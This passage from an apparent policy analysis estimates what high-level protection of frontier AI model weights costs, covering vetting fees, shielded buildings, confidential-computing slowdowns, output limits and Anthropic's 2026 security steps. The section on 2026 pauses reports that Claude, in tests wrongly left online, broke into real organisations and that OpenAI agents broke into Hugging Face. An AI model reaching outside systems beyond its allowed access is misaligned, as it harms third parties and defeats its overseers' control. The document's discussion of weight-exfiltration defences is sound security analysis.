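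How a regulator words its security requirements also affects what they cost. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule that requires a fence could force the university to enclose much of an open campus, while a rule that requires only a secure perimeter might let it control the doors of one building. Flexible rules let a company choose the cheapest adequate measure, but the company then needs people who can write a convincing security plan, and the regulator needs people who can judge it. Cost figures from an industry with rigid rules may therefore be too high for a large AI developer that can design its own protection. A start-up without that expertise might find a rigid rule cheaper to follow.

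### From a contractor's bill to an AI company's

The CMMC figures can give a rough price for RAND's SL3 framework, which, like CMMC, builds on NIST's security publications. If a developer already has the equivalent of the 110 Level 2 requirements, 152 of the 262 controls in RAND's framework remain. The conversion assumes that the average cost of these controls is the same as that of the 24 Level 3 requirements.

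| Step | Assumption | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | Larger contractor, 24 requirements, 2023 dollars | $21.1 million | $4.12 million |
| Date | Prices rise 3 percent a year until 2026 | $23.1 million | $4.50 million |
| Stringency | 152 controls instead of 24 | $146 million | $28.5 million |
| Scale | Three computing environments; the second and third each cost half as much as the first | $292 million | $57 million |

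The three environments might be the clusters that train models, the machines that serve customers, and the network researchers use. The three-year total is $292 million plus three times $57 million, or about $463 million.

The adjustment for stringency is the weakest step. The two lists divide their requirements differently, so one item on RAND's list may be only part of an item on the Department's. Many controls are also policies that require little spending beyond the staff time to write and enforce them. The three-year total is about $116 million if only half of the 152 controls cost anything and the company has one environment to protect, and about $1.4 billion if all of them cost money and the company has six environments that share nothing. The borrowed price therefore supports little more than the conclusion that SL3 plausibly costs a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars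 over three years.

The yearly figure can be checked against the cost of staffing. Under RAND's benchmark, a company of 5,000 people would have a security team of 250. If each member costs $500,000 a year including benefits and equipment, the team costs $125 million, more than twice the $57 million in the table. Part of the difference is probably because the Department's yearly figure covers upkeep of the 24 additional measures and leaves out most of a contractor's ordinary security staff. An AI company also already employs many of those 250 people, so only the rest would add to its security costs.

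OpenAI and Anthropic would probably finish SL3 for commercial reasons, so most of the $463 million belongs in their baseline rather than in the added cost of SL5. Applying the same method directly to SL5 would be a mistake, because a larger value of *s* can represent more controls of the same kind but not a new chip design or a shielded data centre. The contractor's bill includes nothing comparable to those measures, so they need to be priced separately.

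### Vetting people

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts background investigations for other US agencies and publishes its fees. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists a Tier 5 investigation, which is required for Top Secret access, at $5,890, or $6,361 for priority service. A Tier 5 reinvestigation costs $3,230, and a Tier 3 investigation, which is enough for Secret access, costs $455.

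These fees may still be below cost. According to *For Administrators*, a staff page of the US National Institutes of Health, DCSA held or cut its rates for six years to reduce its cash reserves. It then raised them by 10 percent for fiscal year 2026, the start of a multi-year move towards charging the full cost. It left the rates for initial investigations unchanged for 2027. Estimates that run to the end of the decade should probably allow for further increases.

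Vetting 50 custodians of the weights at the Tier 5 rate would cost $294,500, and vetting 2,000 researchers and engineers would cost about $11.8 million. Rescreening all 2,000 every 13 months, the interval in the draft SL5 standard for its highest level, would cost about $6 million a year at the reinvestigation rate. A frontier developer could easily afford either program, so the fees are not a good reason to leave most of the research staff unvetted.

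An AI company can't order these investigations without a government sponsor, which it might get through a classified contract, for instance. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own vetting scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. To run it, a company would have to set up a vetting organisation, monitor employees continuously and take legal advice on what it may ask them. The $5,890 fee covers none of this, and a private investigator may not have access to the same government records. The fee is therefore a poor guide to what a company would pay to achieve the same assurance alone, though it fairly indicates how much work an investigation involves.

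Waiting for clearance may also cost more than the investigation. Top Secret investigations took an average of 163 days in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025 and 57 days three quarters later, according to a government progress report cited in Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, an article on a job board for people with clearances. If a newly hired researcher costs $1 million a year and is half as productive as usual until cleared, a 57-day wait would cost the company about $78,000 and a 163-day wait about $223,000, nearly 40 times the standard investigation fee.

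A company can reduce this loss by giving new employees work outside the protected network, or by starting the vetting before they join. It could also lose candidates who accept another job in the meantime. A company that activates SL5 at short notice needs to clear all its existing employees at once. The average clearance time in ordinary periods is a poor guide to how long 2,000 simultaneous applications would take.

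### Shielded floor space

The CMMC estimates and vetting fees don't include the construction of a secure building. The extra cost of building to SCIF rules with TEMPEST shielding is most naturally measured per square foot. The calculation below assumes $1,000 per square foot, a round number chosen for illustration, which readers can replace with a price from an actual project.

A data hall with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, at 100 kilowatts per rack, holds 1,000 racks. If each rack needs 50 square feet including its share of the aisles, the hall covers 50,000 square feet. An estimate based on floor area alone would be misleading, because a secure office needs only modest power and ventilation, while this hall has to take in 100 megawatts of electricity and remove almost all of it as heat. Each cable and cooling pipe that passes through the shielding is a possible path for signals,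 so the builder has to filter or treat it. The calculation assumes $500,000 per megawatt for this work.

Offices with terminals on the protected network also have to be Red Zones. At 150 square feet per person, 2,000 people need 300,000 square feet.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed extra price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | 50,000 square feet | $1,000 per square foot | $50 million |
| Power and cooling connections | 100 megawatts | $500,000 per megawatt | $50 million |
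| Offices for 2,000 people | 300,000 square feet | $1,000 per square foot | $300 million |
| Alternative: offices for 50 custodians | 7,500 square feet | $1,000 per square foot | $7.5 million |

The total is $400 million if everyone works in a Red Zone and $107.5 million if only the custodians do. These sums leave out the second layer of shielding around the racks, as well as land, guards and the ordinary cost of the building.

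Under these assumptions, shielding the offices costs three times as much as shielding the data hall and its connections, because AI equipment is packed far more densely than people. At a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment, the hall and its connections would cost $1 billion to shield, and the offices would still cost $300 million. For a developer with one mid-sized site, who has to work inside the shielding may matter more than the exact price per square foot. Doubling that price would raise the cheaper total by about half, while moving all 2,000 people into Red Zones would nearly quadruple it.

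The calculation also assumes that the company builds in the protection from the start. Adding it to a finished hall would leave the machines idle during the work, so the company would bear the cost of lost computing time as well as construction.

### How far the comparison holds

Classified facilities resemble an SL5 site in their walls, guards and vetting, but they rarely run hundreds of megawatts of computing equipment. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need updated SCIF rules with additions for AI data centres. The first companies to build such a site would therefore pay for design work and mistakes that later builders could avoid. Running costs could also be higher than at an ordinary SCIF, because technicians have to keep replacing failed equipment inside the protected area.

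A contractor's security spending understates the full cost of protecting a classified site, because the government provides part of the protection at taxpayers' expense. The government investigates the site's staff, tells the site about threats, and tests some systems unusually thoroughly. Federal law also makes it a crime to mishandle the classified documents held there. Mitch and colleagues describe a federal team that spent eight months simulating a sophisticated attack on a civilian agency, and a Defense Department programme that uses classified reports to make its simulated attacks more realistic. An AI company could hire private testers for eight months, but it could not buy the classified intelligence.

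Nuclear plants are another common comparison. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that laboratories working towards advanced AI are more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories than ordinary companies, and should have government-audited data centres and cleared staff. This is a reasonable argument about the stakes, but it doesn't mean the protection would cost the same. A nuclear operator can check for theft by counting its fuel, and a thief has to carry the material past the guards, whereas model weights can be copied over a network while the original stays in place. Prices from nuclear plants would be most useful for estimating the cost of guards, fences and access control, and much less useful for network and chip security.

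Even where the comparison is close, paying the same price doesn't guarantee the same protection. Mitch and colleagues wanted to know which compliance regimes produced the best security, but there was too little public data on how well the regulated organisations performed. They did find that some of the automated scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. They also found that the cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants hadn't been updated in more than a decade.

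Classified sites have also failed to prevent theft. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, took a large number of documents from the US National Security Agency. The government had paid for his vetting and for the secure facility where he worked, and neither stopped him. Nobody knows how many thefts such measures have prevented, because spies who give up leave little evidence and agencies have good reason not to disclose the ones they catch. The price of a classified facility therefore shows what governments consider worth paying for security, which is weaker evidence that the security works than a record of keeping states out would be.

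## Measured slowdowns from protecting the hardware

Engineers can measure how much protection slows a machine by running the same job on it with the protection on and with it off. Nearly all the published tests cover one measure, confidential computing, on NVIDIA's accelerators. The most recent ones use NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 chips. Their results range from a loss of about 1 percent to more than half of a machine's output, mostly because of differences in software and workload.

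### Where the extra work arises

An AI server contains ordinary processors, known as the host, which send data and commands to several accelerators. Confidential computing runs the job in a sealed part of the host's memory that the server's operator cannot read, and extends this protection to the accelerators. This adds work when the machine starts and when data moves into or out of the sealed areas.

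Before the accelerators receive any secret, such as the key that decrypts the model weights, a verification service checks signed reports from the chips to confirm that they are running unmodified code. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says this check typically happens once, at startup, and does not delay individual requests.

Once the weights are in the accelerator's own memory, calculation runs at almost full speed. The chip blocks outside access to that memory and leaves the contents unencrypted, so reading them takes no extra work. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed.

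Moving data into and out of the accelerator is slower in the protected mode. The accelerator cannot read the host's sealed memory, so the host encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area. The accelerator then fetches the data and decrypts it. Results return by the same route. For a single program on the B300, the transfer rate fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang designed for the protected mode.

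Commands take a similar detour. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each command to start a calculation on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 of these commands for every step in which the model added a token to each answer, and the step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut a protected step from 2.41 times its normal length to 1.04 times.

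Accelerators that share a model also exchange data with one another, and Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured an 11 percent fall in bandwidth for large transfers and a rise in delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds for small ones. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, identify another loss of performance. The switch that connects the accelerators can normally add up their partial results in transit, but it lies outside Blackwell's protected area, so the accelerators have to do the adding themselves.

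### Losses when a model answers requests

The table gives the fall in tokens per second in tests on Blackwell chips. "Tuned" software includes changes for confidential computing, and "standard" software does not.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out; tuned | About 3% |
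| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1,024 in, 256 out; tuned | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once; standard | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1,024 or 8,192 in, 1,024 out; tuned | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 128 requests at once; standard | 14% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4, 26 billion, mixture-of-experts | Standard | 28% |
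| Verma and Drean | 1 B300 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 128 in, 128 out; standard | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 1 B300 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 8,192 in, 512 out; standard | 11% |

Differences in software explain much of the spread in measured slowdowns. In the test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the host had to wait after every step for a copy of the result, which left the accelerator idle. Moving that wait to a separate thread and applying other patches reduced the slowdown to less than 1 percent for a larger model on one B200. A frontier developer with its own serving software could probably achieve similarly small slowdowns with some engineering work.

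All of these testers have a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA sells the chips, and the other three teams work for companies in the confidential computing business. This could bias their figures low, although Verma and Drean report some of the highest. The small number of runs is probably a bigger problem. Yin and Wang ran their main tests once each, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise between single runs at about two percentage points, so the difference between 1 percent and 3 percent may be noise.

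Large models and long prompts usually slow down less because much of the added time is a fixed amount per step. If protection adds 2 milliseconds, a step that used to take 10 milliseconds yields 17 percent fewer tokens per second, while a 50-millisecond step yields only 4 percent fewer. Serving many requests at once also lengthens each step, so the fixed delay makes up a smaller share of it. Verma and Drean found that Kimi K2.6, a large model, lost 48 percent of its output on eight B300s with standard software when serving a single short request, and 30 percent when serving 32 long ones.

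The total number of parameters can be a poor guide to the slowdown, though. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it does less calculation for each transfer across a protected boundary. That probably helps explain why the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model lost twice as much as the 31-billion one. It may also explain a result from the H100, a chip from the earlier Hopper generation. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion one that uses only about 3 billion per token. The smaller model lost 15 percent of its unprotected speed and the larger one lost 17.5 percent.

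Protection slows short answers more than long ones for a different reason. Accelerators that share a model exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so the overall slowdown shrinks as the answer gets longer. This also means that longer prompts don't always reduce the slowdown. When Asad and Grunseid split each layer of a model across accelerators, the loss grew from 9.0 percent with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent with 32,000. With another model, whose attention layers they did not split, it fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent.

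### Losses in training

Accelerators exchange data throughout training, so tuned software removes less of the loss.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Kind of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters | 16-bit numbers | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41 billion | 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | About 43 billion, mixture-of-experts | Tuned | 10% |
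| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 30% |

The first three rows show lost output, calculated from longer step times. For example, the 8-bit run took 24 percent longer per step, which means 19 percent less training in the same time. That row deserves little weight because the 8-bit run was slightly slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so a developer would have no reason to choose it. Fine-tuning a small set of weights requires less calculation per step than fine-tuning all of them, but much of the same coordination, so the proportional loss is larger. For training a whole model, the most relevant range is a loss of 10 to 21 percent.

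These losses are far smaller than early research suggested. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated the encryption in software because the researchers had no NVIDIA driver for protected training on several accelerators. On four accelerators, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 figure to about three times.

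It is unclear how much of today's slowdown NVIDIA could still remove. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown in training entirely to encrypted traffic between accelerators and regard it as a hardware limit. But Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per message on Hopper chips, which do not encrypt these links. They suspect that the chips' firmware does extra set-up work for each exchange. If they are right, a firmware update might reduce the slowdown.

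Each training test ran on a single server, but a frontier training run uses thousands of accelerators in many servers. Normally a network card can read an accelerator's memory directly, but the protected mode blocks this. Data moving between servers has to pass through the host at both ends, over the same slow encrypted path as ordinary transfers. Asad and Grunseid describe this problem but don't measure it, so the loss in a frontier training run on these chips could be well above 21 percent. A new industry standard, TDISP, would let network cards and accelerators exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet available for the servers in these tests.

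### From a percentage to a yearly bill

The yearly cost of lost performance is the loss rate times the yearly computing bill:

$$C = \ell \times B$$

Here *B* covers only the computing that runs under protection. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on protected training and research and $4 billion on protected service to customers. If protection reduces output by 12 percent in training and research and 3 percent in service, the lost output is worth $720 million plus $120 million, or $840 million a year. Replacing it would cost more, about $942 million, because the additional machines also run under protection. This total comes from dividing each amount by one minus its loss rate.

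With standard software and a 35 percent loss, the developer would lose $1.4 billion of output from service alone. One percentage point of its $10 billion bill is $100 million a year, enough to employ a large team to tune the software. The formula slightly overstates the cost when accelerators sit idle, because they use less electricity. In the Qwen3 test with standard software, for instance, the protected B200 drew 543 watts instead of 687.

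### Gaps in the measurements

Even exact figures for these chips would only measure the slowdown from weaker protection than SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell still relies on the host processor and that commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

Stronger protection could slow the chip down more. Blackwell runs at nearly full speed partly because the weights are unencrypted in its memory. Encrypting that memory to stop physical attacks would add work to every read of the weights, and a model spends much of its time on these reads when generating text. A tamper-resistant casing might avoid the slowdown but make the chip more expensive. The benchmarks don't cover either option.

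Another gap, according to Yin and Wang, is that customers cannot yet verify the software that manages the switch between accelerators. Experts also seem to regard current hardware as incomplete. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures to improve AI security, and developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Ranking the module at all would make little sense if existing chips already provided that protection.

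The protected mode also switches off detailed timing tools on the accelerator, because timings can reveal secrets. Engineers therefore have less information when they try to make their software faster, and a benchmark of the finished software does not measure the extra hours they spend.

The tests cover only NVIDIA's chips, while some developers use several kinds. According to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's chips, and Google's did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator. Losses may also change with NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no test results. VentureBeat lists Rubin as 2.5 times as fast as the Blackwell B300 series at one common kind of calculation. If the fixed delays stay the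 same, they will take up a larger share of each step on the faster chip. Yin and Wang found a similar pattern within the Blackwell generation, where the same serving software lost about 10 percent on a slower chip and 26 percent on the B300.

### Limits on outbound data

A limit on how much data can leave the protected machines does not slow calculation, but it can prevent a company from using the results. The limit works because a model is much larger than its answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes of text, so a one-terabyte model is as large as 250 million such answers. A few dozen researchers who ask questions in text would hardly notice the limit.

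Limiting output would slow a commercial service far more than confidential computing does. In Asad and Grunseid's test, eight B200s with confidential computing produced about 5,700 tokens per second while handling 128 requests at once. RAND's example for SL4, a yearly output limit of 5 percent of the weights' size, allows about 400 tokens per second for a one-terabyte model. One server running at the B200s' rate would therefore lose 93 percent of its usable output, compared with about 5 percent from confidential computing at the same load. To avoid that loss, the company would have to raise the limit to about 72 percent of the weights' size per year. Compressing the text would help severalfold, but a large service would have to share the limit among many such servers. Checking outputs may cost much less than limiting them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying LLM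 Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that checking outputs for stolen weights can provide strong protection at "minimal additional cost to inference providers".

Internal use can also reach the limit. In the draft SL5 design, AI models that do research run their experiments outside the Weight Enclave but still on the isolated network, so their code and instructions have to cross the enclave's boundary. If 1,000 AI agents each sent out ten tokens per second, together they would need 25 times the 400 tokens per second in RAND's example. Their intermediate reasoning could stay inside the enclave, so the slowdown depends on how much of their text has to leave.

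Training across several sites requires sending far more data between them. Each site trains a copy of the model on different examples, and the sites regularly combine the resulting changes to the weights. There is roughly one change per weight, so a full exchange is about as large as the model itself. Under a limit of 5 percent of the model's size a year, one exchange would use up 20 years' allowance. Even if engineers compressed the changes a hundredfold, the sites could combine them only five times a year, whereas conventional training combines them at every step.

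Carrying the changes on encrypted disks avoids the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could use disks to combine their changes once a day during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. If each training step took ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the sites' copies of the model could become very different. The couriers would cost much less than the extra computing needed to make up for such rare exchanges, and more computing might not make up for them at all.

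## What AI companies have spent and given up so far

AI companies themselves provide the best evidence of what they lose when engineers leave their projects to work on security, or when a training run starts late. Benchmarks can show how much slower a protected chip runs, but they don't measure these losses. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first standalone developer of frontier AI to list, because OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027.

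### People moved to security

The companies' written safety policies are a poor guide to cost. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The companies tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them in advance. They can also narrow promises that turn out to be expensive. According to ailabwatch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety plans, Anthropic exempted many insiders from its ASL-3 standard at the last minute, presumably because it could not meet the original version.

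By 2025 Anthropic had built an in-house security team and had said it would sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark of 5 percent of staff, a company of that size would have a security team of about 265.

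In late November Anthropic announced a transfer of staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If the total is 150, that is nearly 3 percent of the workforce. At an assumed $1 million each, their pay and benefits come to $150 million a year.

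Anthropic was already paying these people, so its payroll does not rise by $150 million. It loses the work they would otherwise have done, which it presumably valued at more than their pay. The company's revenue averages $6.6 million per employee, but that figure doesn't show how much revenue depends on any one engineer.

Only part of this cost goes toward preventing theft. ynet, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the first few dozen people were moving to security tasks. According to Mathur's fuller account, they went to security, alignment (making models behave as people intend), monitoring, and safeguards. If a quarter of the 150 work on preventing theft, their share of the payroll is $37.5 million a year; if three quarters do, it is $112.5 million. Some of the work serves several purposes, since a system that detects an employee copying model weights might also detect an AI agent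 doing it.

Anthropic has also introduced stricter limits on the computers its staff use for development, according to ynet. Such rules cost little to write but take a little time from many people. If they took ten minutes of each eight-hour day from 3,000 technical employees, Anthropic would lose the work of 62.5 full-time employees, worth $62.5 million a year at the same assumed pay. That is comparable to the cost of the staff transfers.

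### Work on computers and software

The clearest spending on theft prevention is on Anthropic's highly restricted computing clusters, where it trains and runs its most sensitive models. Mathur reports that the company designed them to make its weights and underlying technology harder to steal. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is therefore already doing some of what RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend, though its restricted clusters are not necessarily air-gapped.

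Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which RAND expected companies to need to do at SL4. Anthropic's model Claude is speeding up this work, so an estimate that assumes human programmers do all of it may be too high. The new code still needs checking, and at SL5 a company could hardly leave the checking to an AI model that an attacker might have manipulated.

The cost of repairing existing systems is easier to estimate roughly. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has repaired over 18,000 flaws in its own systems. If each repair took two to eight hours of engineering time at $500 an hour, the total would be about $18 million to $72 million. Most of that cost probably belongs in the baseline, because ordinary criminals could use many of the same flaws.

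### Pauses that had nothing to do with theft

AI companies interrupted or postponed a good deal of work in 2026, but not all of this was done to prevent theft. Several of the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own models got into other organisations' computers. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* reports that Anthropic ran 141,006 cybersecurity tests on Claude that should have had no internet access. An error left some of them connected, and Claude broke into real organisations, apparently taking them for part of the test. Anthropic discovered this only when it audited its tests, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

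OpenAI paused some training after that break-in, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. These pauses were meant to stop models from escaping and would have been just as necessary if no foreign state had wanted the weights.

Anthropic postponed other work for different reasons. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company held back some launches while it improved its detection of misuse, and delayed full internal use of an advanced model to test it further. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, adds that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and considered it too dangerous for the public.

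| Step in 2026 | Main reason | Part of the cost of preventing theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted clusters | Protecting weights and research secrets | Yes |
| Replacing outside software | More secure internal systems | Mostly |
| Moving staff | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Partly |
| Delaying the next training run | Security of weights, and alignment | Partly |
| Holding back launches | Misuse by customers | No |
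| Delaying internal use of a model | Testing and monitoring | No |
| Suspending cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Models reaching outside systems | No |
| OpenAI's training pause | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |

A test network with no physical connection to the internet would probably have kept Claude away from those organisations and made theft harder. A company that builds an SL5 network for its weights might also avoid some future incidents and the pauses that follow them. The added security cost doesn't account for this benefit, so it may overstate what the company gives up overall.

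### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for a new model by more than a month, according to NDTV. The company said it did this to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property. This is the strongest evidence of a delay caused by theft prevention.

Amodei (2026) gave a slightly different account on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no incident prompted it. Its main purpose, in this account, is to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model.

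Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as referring to the same delay. This is almost certainly right, since six weeks is more than a month and both concern the start of pretraining. Treating them as separate events would count the same delay twice. The stated reasons also differ, which affects how much of the delay to attribute to security. The whole delay was to prevent theft if the prospectus gives the full explanation, but some of it was for alignment if the essay does.

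If the security and alignment work happen at the same time, security delays training only for as long as it outlasts the alignment work. If security takes six weeks and alignment takes two, security adds four weeks of delay, because training would have started two weeks late anyway. If both take six weeks, security adds nothing. Anthropic has not published the two schedules, so security could account for anywhere from none to all of the delay.

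The delay is also at least six weeks. A move from 1 November to 31 January would be 13 weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei is prepared to extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. However, the company continues research on a smaller scale, according to UA.News, and it released two new models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

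### What six weeks could cost

One way to estimate the cost of the delay is to value the computing that sits idle. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, or $228 million a week. The example assumes that the postponed run would have used 40 percent of this computing and that this 40 percent sits unused for six weeks.

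Another way is to assume that the delay postpones revenue. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is about $1.29 billion a week. The example assumes that the new model would raise revenue by 20 percent and that the delay costs the company six weeks of that increase.

| Assumption | Calculation | Cost |
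|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $5.93 billion ÷ 26 weeks × 6 weeks × 40% | $547 million |
| Later revenue | $16.8 billion ÷ 13 weeks × 6 weeks × 20% | $1.55 billion in revenue |
| Later revenue, after the costs of making the sales | $1.55 billion × 66% | $1.02 billion |

The last line uses Tom's Hardware's estimate of the share of revenue Anthropic had left in the first half of the year after paying for marketing, partner fees and the computing needed to serve customers. This share is the better figure for a cost estimate because a company that doesn't make a sale also avoids these expenses.

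Adding the $547 million to the $1.02 billion would count the same six-week delay twice. Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing whether or not it trains a model, so the delay doesn't create a new computing bill. The company loses what those computers would have produced. An estimator can value that loss by what the computing cost or by what the resulting model would have earned.

A company can also rent extra machines to catch up. If it makes up three of the six weeks, the cost is the extra rent plus about $510 million for three weeks of delayed revenue. The two amounts can be added because they cover different weeks. The rent could be high, since Anthropic says computing capacity it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit.

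The idle-computing figure is probably too high for Anthropic in one respect. The company uses the same computers for training, research and customers, and its customers want more capacity than it has, so it could use the idle machines to serve them. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $6.84 of revenue for each dollar of computing that served customers. Additional capacity would presumably earn less, but 15 percent of that rate would cover the whole $547 million, so delaying a training run could bring in money for a while.

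In another respect the figure is too low, because Anthropic's computing capacity is growing fast. One contract, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Leaving that capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion.

The revenue figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new model would raise revenue by 20 percent. If it raised revenue by only 5 percent, the loss after expenses would be about $256 million. At the other extreme, the delay might set back all of the company's growth by six weeks. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent from the second quarter to the third. At that pace, a six-week setback would mean about 16 percent less revenue at any given time, or $2.6 billion in a quarter the size of the third. That estimate is surely too high for one postponed run, because growth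 also depends on existing models, sales staff and computing capacity.

### The cost in lead over rivals

Amodei measures the delay against the companies' leads over their rivals rather than in dollars. He thinks the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would equal almost half of a three-month lead over a US rival, and 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months over China.

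This loss may grow as research gets faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated, according to WPXI, that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a complete six-week stop would lose about as much progress as a 12-week stop would have in 2025. The postponed run is less than a complete stop, but a security measure that delays work by a fixed number of weeks still loses more progress as research speeds up.

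The 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's essay is very weak evidence that the six-week delay cost the company little. Tech Trenches points out that the shares were joining major stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, before the shares started trading, so their opening price may already have reflected it.

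### How far to trust the companies' record

Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts, but still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That reasoning seems fair, though it supports the existence of a delay better than its exact length, and it doesn't support the split between security and alignment or any dollar amount.

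Anthropic also had a different reason to mention the delay each time. Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about anything that might reduce profits, and NDTV notes that Anthropic listed lost revenue and ground lost to competitors among the risks of pausing. In his essay, Amodei argues for regulation that would slow the whole industry, and a voluntary sacrifice helps his case. He writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not.

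Companies' omissions may matter more than their exaggerations. A company has little reason to announce that it rejected a security measure as too expensive. The public record therefore consists mainly of measures that companies judged affordable, and is likely to make strong security look cheaper than it is. OpenAI's reply to the *Financial Times*, as Protothema reports it, contains no figures.

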